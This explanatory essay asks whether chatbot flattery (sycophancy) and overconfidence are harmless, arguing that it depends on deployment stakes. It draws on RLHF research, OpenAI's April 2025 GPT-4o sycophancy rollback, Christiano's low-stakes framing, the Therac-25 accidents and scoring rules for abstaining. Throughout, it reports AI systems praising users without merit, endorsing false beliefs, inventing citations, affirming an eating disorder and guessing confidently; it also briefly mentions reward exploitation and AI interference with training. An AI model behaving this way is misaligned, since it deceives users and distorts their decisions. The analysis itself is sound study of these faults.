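# How deployment stakes decide whether flattery and overconfidence in chatbots are benign

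## What flattery and overconfidence are, and why some call them harmless

Flattery and overconfidence are two common faults of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot flatters when it agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the facts support, which researchers call sycophancy. It is overconfident when it states answers with more certainty than its accuracy justifies. Both faults have roots in training, part of which rewards answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

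Flattery and overconfidence usually do little harm in casual conversation. Someone who hears that a mediocre limerick is brilliant loses very little, and this is the main reason some call these faults harmless. Opponents argue that they are harmless because the conversation is casual, and that the same behaviour becomes serious when the user is choosing a drug dose, drafting a court filing or letting the software act unsupervised.

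Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to the Greek words for "fig" and "to show", and point out that its historical sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a person with a motive. The usual test for sycophancy in a chatbot doesn't require a motive. Researchers ask the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint of what the user believes, and check whether the answer changes. Batzner and colleagues also object that the field has five main ways of measuring sycophancy and that none of this research examines how people perceive the answers.

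Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. A model is overconfident if only 60% of such claims are true.

### Praise, agreement and invention

Suppose a woman writing an item for her neighbourhood newsletter wrongly claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. She pastes her draft into a chatbot and asks for an opinion and a source she can cite.

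A bad reply might open by calling her three sentences masterful, which is praise. It might then confirm that astronauts on the lunar surface could see the wall, which endorses a false belief. It might end by citing the title and page number of a NASA report that does not exist. Researchers call this fabrication, or hallucination, which means presenting invented content as fact. If the reply states all this without expressing any doubt, it is also overconfident.

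People often treat these behaviours as one, but they have different triggers. The false agreement depends on the writer revealing her belief; if she had asked neutrally whether the wall is visible from the Moon, the same chatbot might well have said no. Fabrication requires only a request that the model cannot meet honestly. Praise may involve no factual claim. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys. They exclude errors the model would make without any hint, and note that other researchers use the word more broadly to include emotional validation and excessive praise.

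Some evidence suggests that different kinds of sycophancy involve different internal activity in a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three supposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations in which a user applies social pressure. A classifier given only the output text identified the mode correctly just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. Fixing one kind of sycophancy may therefore leave another untouched, and a reader of the transcript may not notice which one remains.

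### How training on human approval works

To build a chatbot, a company starts with a base model, a network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Engineers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or earlier models, and train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters look at a prompt with two or more candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Collecting a human verdict on every answer the chatbot produces in training would be far too slow, so engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to the comparisons. It gives any answer a single score, $r$. In the most widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

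$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that a lead of one point stands for a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The chatbot then writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

This loop favours true answers only as far as raters recognise and reward them. Companies do mix in other signals, and OpenAI's list includes correctness and safety as well as whether users like the answer. If raters even slightly prefer answers that side with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and the chatbot gets higher scores by siding with the user. Agreement then becomes a preference exploit, a behaviour that wins raters' approval but isn't what they would want if they knew more.

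The classic demonstration is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants' feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions was more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. In another test, the user credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants could all name the true author if asked, but they often analysed John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath because the user had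 said it was hers.

Those products and percentages are long out of date, but the paper's findings about human raters have aged better. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the human had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the bias in any one human judgement was modest.

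They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe because the researchers had picked each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters without internet access tended to prefer the truthful explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

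The paper did not establish that RLHF always makes flattery worse. Two kinds of flattery rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds they measured fell. Some flattery was also present before reinforcement learning began.

Shapira and colleagues supply a theory that accounts for such mixed results. In the idealised case, training turns the starting model's probability for each answer $y$ into

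$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. An invented example shows what this does. Say the starting model agrees with some false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores one point above every correcting one. At $\beta = 1$ agreement rises to 40%, and at $\beta = 3$ to 83%. Reverse the scores and the same arithmetic drives agreement down. If the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood, there is little to amplify. Everything turns on which kind of answer the reward model favours for the prompt in question.

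Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers then increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure can be read either way, because corrections scored higher on most prompts, but agreement scored higher too often for the problem to be called rare.

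They also offer an untested conjecture that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the reply, as happens when a user clicks the thumbs-up button in a chat window.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 openly available checkpoints, or saved versions, from five model families, at each stage from base model to release. One form of it, dropping a correct answer because the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every checkpoint after further training. That training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so the finding does not show that human ratings alone are the cause.

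There is less evidence that approval rewards a sure tone. A rater who cannot check an answer must judge it mostly by how it reads, and a flat statement probably reads better than a hedged one. The raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had no internet access and sometimes picked the convincing falsehood, which is consistent with this explanation. But the experiment varied whether an answer agreed with the user, and did not isolate how certain it sounded. Both studies do suggest that a user can learn little from a model's firmness. Sharma and colleagues saw assistants abandon correct answers they had just called highly certain. Yao and colleagues found that when the user's objection names an alternative, most models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

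### How often current models guess

Overconfidence remains common in late 2026, and it varies widely between companies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience and reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it does not know the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 11% and 4%.

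Argon answered 48% of all the questions correctly, and the 4% is the share of wrong answers among the other 52%. So in a hundred questions, it gave about two wrong answers and declined about fifty times. Carbon answered 58% correctly and gave about five wrong answers per hundred questions. If Carbon guessed as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would give about 25 wrong answers.

Greater knowledge does not stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and still guesses at more than half of what it doesn't know. The rate of guessing has not fallen steadily either. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but two months later GPT-6 Astra's successor was at 59%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in October that it had revised its questions,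 so figures from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable. But GPT-6 Astra scored 51% on the old set and 50% on the new one, which suggests that the revision does not explain the rise.

These rates measure only whether a model will say that it doesn't know. Measuring calibration in the strict sense would require each model to attach a confidence to every answer. Google's results show that a leading model can admit ignorance most of the time. But a user of Argon gets no answer to half of these questions, and many users would rather have a guess.

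### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a commercial product lasted less than a week. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company described what followed in two posts, a short one on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the new signal probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats also made the problem worse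 in some cases. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody in the hands-on testing named flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and trial results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

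Users quickly noticed the flattery, and one complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, of "absurd, unearned praise" that called people brilliant, visionary, even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT also wrote affirmations celebrating going hungry, at the request of a user posing as someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Journalists who wanted to write about the fault soon contacted the software developer Simon Willison, and Willison (2025) called it "a big story".

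OpenAI withdrew the model quickly. It watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model had been fully deployed for roughly three days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

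### The case for calling these failures benign

The GPT-4o episode is the main evidence for the view that such failures are mild and become obvious on their own. Anyone who argues that stakes decide whether these failures are benign has to answer that view. The case for it below combines the facts that most favour it and is not any one author's argument.

Those who call these faults harmless argue first that they are easy to notice. When a chatbot with millions of users calls ordinary people divine, some of them will post screenshots. Pre-release tests missed the fault in GPT-4o, but ordinary use exposed it within days. It was also easy to fix, because OpenAI had kept the old version and could restore it without fully understanding the new one. In the meantime, most users received only some embarrassing praise, which adults know how to discount whether it comes from people or software.

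Those who call flattery harmless also argue that it comes from a badly weighted training signal and involves no hidden purpose, so engineers can find the weight and change it. Research partly supports this. Raters in Sharma and colleagues' study generally preferred the truth, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. They have not yet tried the penalty in practice, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement. The low guessing rates of Google's models show that overconfidence can be reduced with effort too. A defender can add that warmth helps make a chatbot useful, and that a little excess is acceptable in return.

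OpenAI states one premise of this case in its longer post, where it says that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. But OpenAI did not conclude that the problems are minor. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, as other safety risks do, and said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

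The case for calling these behaviours harmless is strongest for praise, which made the GPT-4o update conspicuous, and weaker for the others. A person who holds a false belief is poorly placed to notice when a chatbot endorses it, and some users have become more deluded this way in long exchanges. An invented reference looks like a real one until somebody searches for it, as lawyers who filed fake citations have found out. The people in OpenAI's own trial liked the update, and it was the user base as a whole that raised the alarm. That does little to help an individual who has already acted on a bad answer.

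The rollback also removed less flattery than it seems to have. It took away the excess and restored a model that OpenAI described only as more balanced. The milder flattery that Sharma and colleagues had measured two years earlier caused no scandal or emergency withdrawal. The April failure did little harm to most of the people it affected because somebody noticed it soon, OpenAI could reverse it, and little of value had depended on any one reply. That last condition is close to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, in which no small number of an AI's decisions matters much.

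## Whether "low-stakes" describes the behaviour or its setting

Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, introduced "low-stakes" as a technical term in 2021. A setting is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, and we care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than engineers need to collect new data and retrain it. A chatbot that writes limericks fits this definition well, because one awful limerick does almost no harm and the company has plenty of time to notice a bad run of them.

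Christiano wanted to divide the problem of making AI do what people intend into parts that researchers could work on separately, not to defend flattery. One part is finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. Another is preventing a trained system from failing disastrously on inputs unlike its training data. Low stakes remove most of the worry about unfamiliar inputs, because engineers can train the system on new cases as they come in, and by assumption its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

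### Christiano's bound

The formal version separates how bad one decision can be from how quickly engineers can respond. An AI makes $T$ decisions in a row. The symbol $\rho$ (the Greek letter rho) stands for the largest loss that any one of them can cause, supposing that the AI behaves ideally from then on. The AI makes $k$ decisions before retraining catches up with any given one. Christiano's goal is a system whose total shortfall, compared with an ideal system, is at most

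$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

where $O$ means "no more than some fixed multiple of".

The bound is encouraging because the permitted shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. Going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies the permitted shortfall by only 10, so the average shortfall allowed per decision drops to a tenth, and it keeps falling as the number of decisions grows. But this is reassuring only if $\rho k$, the most damage the AI can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

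An invented example shows how much the possible damage depends on $\rho$. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies before its engineers can correct a fault. If the worst possible reply costs 10p, the total damage cannot exceed £100,000. If the worst reply costs £100,000, the ceiling rises to £100 billion, even though the model and the speed of repair are the same. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o limited $k$ but had no effect on $\rho$, which depended on what people were doing with the replies.

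The definition of $\rho$ also accounts for reversibility, because it assumes ideal behaviour afterwards and so counts only the damage that later good behaviour cannot undo. For example, a chatbot can later retract its praise of a limerick, but it can't undo someone's swallowing a pill.

The bound has two limitations for chatbots. Mathematicians have proved the square-root rate for convex problems, which have a bowl-shaped error surface, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks in practice but has no proof. The argument also assumes that the training signal is correct. If a reward model scores agreement more highly, as some did in Shapira and colleagues' tests, retraining makes the chatbot agree more, so low stakes limit the harm from flattery but do not eliminate it.

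### An assumption about the world

Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, observed that low stakes are an assumption about the environment, not the AI system. Shah compared this with another simplifying assumption, that the AI is trying to maximise the true reward. Engineers are supposed to produce that behaviour, so it is easy to assume too much of it, while an assumption about the environment is harder to abuse. Christiano agreed, and said he liked the low-stakes assumption partly because it is about "the problem you face".

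On this usage, then, "low-stakes" cannot describe flattery or overconfidence at all. It describes limerick-writing, or some other use.

The separation isn't perfect, as Christiano acknowledged. The value of $\rho$ depends partly on the AI and how its engineers train it, because a system able to interfere with its own training would itself raise the stakes. Chatbots could have a milder version of this effect if their flattery leads people to trust them with larger decisions, since the behaviour would then have changed its own setting. Whether people respond that way is an empirical question.

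It is also unclear who the "we" are who care very little about a few decisions. Christiano had in mind disasters on the scale of AI systems seizing resources from humanity, and the bound compares possible damage with the total value at stake across all the AI's decisions. For a company whose chatbot holds hundreds of millions of conversations, one fatal answer about a drug is a tiny fraction of that total. But the patient asks perhaps five questions, and their life depends on one of the answers, so no later retraining can make up for the loss. People who call medical advice high-stakes are therefore extending Christiano's term from civilisation to the individual. This is reasonable, but it means that one chatbot can be low-stakes for its maker and high-stakes for some of its users.

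Christiano also warned that low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people could not understand what AI systems were doing, things could get steadily worse with no single decision to blame. A chatbot that endorses small falsehoods for millions of people might do harm in this way, because no single endorsement would be worth investigating and nobody would be measuring their combined effect.

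*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe after training it through debates between AI systems. The argument relies on a low-stakes setting, meaning one in which it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. The paper suggests that some highly consequential work could be low-stakes in this sense, such as using early advanced AI for safety research under careful controls. If the setting doesn't meet this condition, the claim about low stakes is false by definition. The claim that the error rate will stay steady during use also becomes false, because engineers can no longer rely on correcting the system as it goes. The same system with the same training would then need a new safety argument.

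### Whether safety is a property of the model

A 2024 debate about AI safety in general centred on much the same distinction. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argued that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only if one specifies where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary note about a project deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To stop a model from ever writing a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

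Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, so it gives less support than its title suggests to the view that stakes decide everything. They say their argument applies to many other failures "though less strongly", and they place overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope. They write that it makes sense to study models to understand those harms, and they cite an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers to questions about elections.

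They have good reason to make that distinction. A phishing email can be flawless as an email, leaving nothing in the model's output to fix. But if a chatbot says two medicines are safe together when they are not, its output is wrong whether or not anyone acts on it. Their point about missing information still applies, because a chatbot asked about those medicines often cannot tell whether the user is writing a detective story or planning to take the pills.

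Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers should sometimes act on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This position fits false endorsement better than the phishing argument does. If a developer makes a model less willing to confirm mistakes, every hospital, law firm and teenager using it benefits. A hospital that adds a pharmacist's check protects only its own patients, but the check also catches mistakes unrelated to flattery.

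Much of this disagreement is about whether to fix the model or its setting, which is a separate question from what makes a fault severe. A fault can lie wholly in the model and still be serious mostly because of where the model is used. Engineers have known of such cases for decades, including one in which a machine killed people.

### The bug that only blew fuses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, government files and correspondence.

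One of the faults occurred when an operator corrected a treatment quickly, usually by moving the cursor back up to change X-rays to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished editing within that time, the software could miss the change. Part of the machine was then set for the corrected treatment while other parts kept the settings for the original one. Practised operators were the most likely to trigger the fault because they typed fast. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, it caused two overdoses in three weeks, and both patients died.

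An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked after a Therac-20 that students used to learn radiation therapy. Whenever a new class began, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The students' unusual corrections at the console were triggering the same fault that had killed patients in Texas.

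Nobody in Chicago was harmed, because the Therac-20 had independent electrical circuits that stopped the beam from turning on when the settings did not match. Leveson and Turner describe the error on that machine as "just a nuisance". For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware protection and relied more on software. The same error was lethal on the Therac-25 because that protection was missing.

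The Therac-20's harmless record had also hidden the bug, which nobody recognised until the accidents. The manufacturer's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the newer machine used some of the Therac-20's routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software used heavily in an old system will be safe in a new one, and write that safety "is not a quality of the software itself".

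A company that moves a chatbot from casual conversation into a clinic could wrongly assume that it will stay harmless there. Millions of untroubled chats show that the chatbot did little visible harm where small errors didn't matter, but they are weak evidence about how often it endorses false beliefs, since a user who never acts on an endorsement may never discover that it was false.

Leveson and Turner criticised the programming as well as the missing hardware, and wanted engineers to build safety into the code and also assure it at the level of the whole system. They did not think repairing one bug would be enough. After the Tyler accidents, the manufacturer told clinics to disable the editing key, and nine months later another patient received an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The lesson for chatbots would be to reduce false endorsement and also install checks that work when that fails.

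The comparison with the Therac-20 is weak in one respect, because the software's confidence has no effect on a fuse. In much ordinary use of a chatbot, the only safeguard is the user's own judgement, and flattery and a sure tone act directly on that judgement. A fairer parallel would be a Therac-20 whose software could keep its fuses from tripping. Another difference favours chatbots, which respond to the text they receive. A chatbot might become more careful when a user mentions a sick child, whereas the Therac software behaved identically with or without the protective circuits.

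### How security engineers score a flaw

Computer security handles the same problem more formally. Researchers commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a US non-profit called FIRST maintains. Version 4.0, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), describes a flaw separately from its setting. Base metrics describe the flaw's intrinsic qualities, such as how easily an attacker can use it. Environmental metrics describe one customer's circumstances, such as how much that customer depends on the software and what other protection is in place. Separate Threat metrics record whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

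A flaw that attackers can normally reach over the internet is less serious on a machine in an isolated network and more serious on one that controls something that could injure a person. The scheme has a special "Safety" value for software that is dangerous because of how or where it is installed.

The vendor or another assessor usually supplies the Base metrics, but only the customer has the information for the Environmental ones, so the US government's National Vulnerability Database does not provide Environmental assessments. FIRST's user guide, which CISO2CISO (2023) republished, warns that the Base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

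A published rate of flattery or guessing resembles a Base score because it describes the model under standard conditions, and someone still has to combine it with the facts of a particular use. A hospital with a security department is used to doing this. But a general-purpose chatbot has no single environment. The same product writes limericks and answers questions about pills, sometimes for the same person on the same day, and most users have no analyst to assess the risk of each use.

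In CVSS, FIRST also assumes the worst case when nobody has described the environment. Someone who calls flattery or other chatbot faults benign because most conversations are casual does the opposite and assumes the mildest case. The cautious rule has a drawback too, since a chatbot that treated every conversation as an emergency would be tiresome and would hedge even on trivial requests, such as those for limericks.

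### Expected harm per conversation

A simple formula can put the behaviour and its setting into one calculation. Let $q$ be the chance that the chatbot endorses a false belief in a conversation, $a$ the chance that the user then acts on it, $c$ the chance that someone catches the error before it does damage, and $L$ the average loss if nobody does. The expected harm per conversation is

$$H = q \cdot a \cdot (1-c) \cdot L$$

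Only $q$ is mainly a fact about the model. The other terms depend mostly on the user and the surroundings.

The numbers in the table are invented. The first row describes a casual conversation with a chatbot that often endorses mistakes. In the second row, a developer has cut false endorsements by a factor of nine, but the possible loss is a thousand times larger. The last two rows keep the larger loss and add a warier user and an outside check.

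| Invented case | $q$ | $a$ | $c$ | $L$ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual question | 18% | 50% | 50% | £10 | £0.45 |
| Serious question, better model | 2% | 50% | 50% | £10,000 | £50 |
| The same, with a warier user and a good check | 2% | 20% | 95% | £10,000 | £2 |
| The same, with a nearly perfect check | 2% | 20% | 99% | £10,000 | £0.40 |

The better model causes about 111 times as much expected harm in the serious setting as the worse model does in the casual one (1,000 / 9 ≈ 111). A developer could truthfully announce a large reduction in flattery while the average harm per conversation went up, because people had started asking the chatbot more serious questions.

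The ninefold improvement is still worth having, because without it the serious conversation in the second row would cost £450. The last row shows that high stakes do not guarantee high expected harm. Its figure is slightly lower than the casual chat's because the user acts less readily and a check catches 99 errors in 100. Hospitals and courts have checks of this kind, but how well they work against a chatbot's errors is an empirical question.

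Casual conversations can do more harm in total even if each does less on average. With these figures, that happens when people hold more than 111 casual conversations for every serious one, which illustrates Christiano's warning. The calculation assumes that small harms can be added together, which seems doubtful for embarrassment over a poem and more plausible for false beliefs about vaccines.

The formula leaves out two things that bias its estimate of harm in opposite directions. Someone who already believes a falsehood might have acted on it without asking a chatbot, so $a$ should count only the extra chance of acting that the endorsement creates. Otherwise the formula overstates the harm. The terms are also not independent. If a confident reply makes the user more likely to act and less likely to check, the behaviour that sets $q$ also raises $a$ and lowers $c$. Multiplying separately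 measured values from calmer conditions would then understate the harm.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Overconfidence needs a different calculation, because a chatbot that is unsure can choose whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule with a stated confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

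$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right, and a right answer earns 1 point. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score is $0.8 - 1.8 = -1.0$. The model has the same knowledge and would write the same answer in both cases, but it should give that answer only in the first and say "I don't know" in the second.

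When a chatbot guesses without a warning, the setting affects both how much damage a wrong answer does and whether the chatbot was right to answer. A guess with an 80% chance of being correct is fine in a pub quiz but not in a pharmacy. A false endorsement, by contrast, is a mistake in any setting, even where it does no harm.

The scoring rule can also translate stakes into a required level of confidence. If a wrong answer does $\lambda$ times as much damage as a right one does good, the break-even confidence is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A ratio of 1 requires 50% confidence, and a ratio of 1,000 requires 99.9%. The threshold depends on this ratio, not on the size of the stakes alone, because a correct answer about a drug dose can also be very valuable. If the user could ring a pharmacist instead, a right answer from the chatbot saves ten minutes and a wrong one could kill, so the threshold should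 be extremely high. For someone alone on a mountain with no signal and a chatbot running on the phone, saying "I don't know" also does harm, and a good guess might be the best help available. The rule treats abstention as harmless, which is often wrong in an emergency.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech think current tests push models to guess everywhere. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores the same as an error and a guess can only help. Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

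Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect real harm, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would instead state a confidence threshold in the instructions. A model that could adjust to the stated threshold could then be the best choice at every threshold. Without one, they argue, models must trade off answering more against erring less, and no single model will be best in general unless it is always right. A chatbot sold to everyone with one fixed readiness to guess must therefore guess too often for some users or too rarely for others.

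The argument needs a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer at a threshold of 0.85 earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. According to the paper, the rule gives the model an incentive to abstain but does not ensure that it knows its true probability of success. A model that estimates its chance at 95% when it is really 80% will answer at a 0.9 threshold and lose points on average.

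### Whether models adjust when the stakes change

We have so far assumed that chatbots behave the same way whatever the setting. If they instead became much more careful as stakes rose, they might flatter and guess freely in casual chat but hardly at all in a pharmacy. Their casual behaviour would then be a poor guide to serious use because it would overstate the risk.

Tests with stated penalties give this idea only limited support. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a wrong answer would lose them from a fraction of a point to 100 points, while a right one would earn 1. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is about 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on very hard tests where they were often wrong. Their stated confidence also hardly changed. Telling them to use their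 confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence carried some useful information about their uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues applied the break-even rule externally to each model's stated confidence, scores improved. On one difficult test with high penalties, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17, a substantial gain but still below the 0 it would have scored by refusing every question.

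More recent work shows that a model can look cautious while largely ignoring the penalty for being wrong. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the kind of threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the penalty for an error nine times as large, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, the models barely responded to the threshold.

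Larger models do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained. Moon also describes work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models became more cautious at higher thresholds but did not follow the instruction exactly, and sometimes abstained too often. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure.

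These experiments all stated the stakes in the prompt as a number of points. Real users rarely do that, but they do mention a rash, a court date or a daughter, and developers may have trained a model to be careful around such words even if it ignores an abstract penalty. A model may also be careful when the danger is obvious and careless when it is implicit, as when someone asks a bland question about two medicines without saying why. Experiments that use quiz points cannot distinguish these cases. They also measured guessing, not flattery, so they do not show whether a model disagrees with a mistaken user more firmly when a mistake would do serious harm.

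### Whether praise belongs in the argument

Plain praise is the best candidate for a fault that is mild in almost any setting. If a chatbot gives a nurse the correct dose and calls the question superb, the compliment may be irritating, but the patient still receives the right amount. In the formula, such praise adds nothing to $q$ because there is no false belief for the chatbot to endorse, so raising $L$ makes no difference. People who call this kind of flattery harmless are right about the behaviour itself, not just its setting.

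The exemption is narrower than it sounds because much praise implies a claim. Calling a limerick brilliant implies little that anyone could act on, but calling a business plan brilliant implies that the business will probably succeed, and the user may be about to remortgage a house. "I'm proud of you for trusting your instincts" is usually a compliment, but it is medical advice when the instinct was to stop taking a prescribed drug. The useful distinction is whether the user could rely on the reply when making a decision. Agreement usually gives the user something to act on, but warmth alone usually doesn't. Constant compliments might also make a user more willing to believe the next factual claim, which would raise $a$ without changing $q$.

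### Evidence that could settle it

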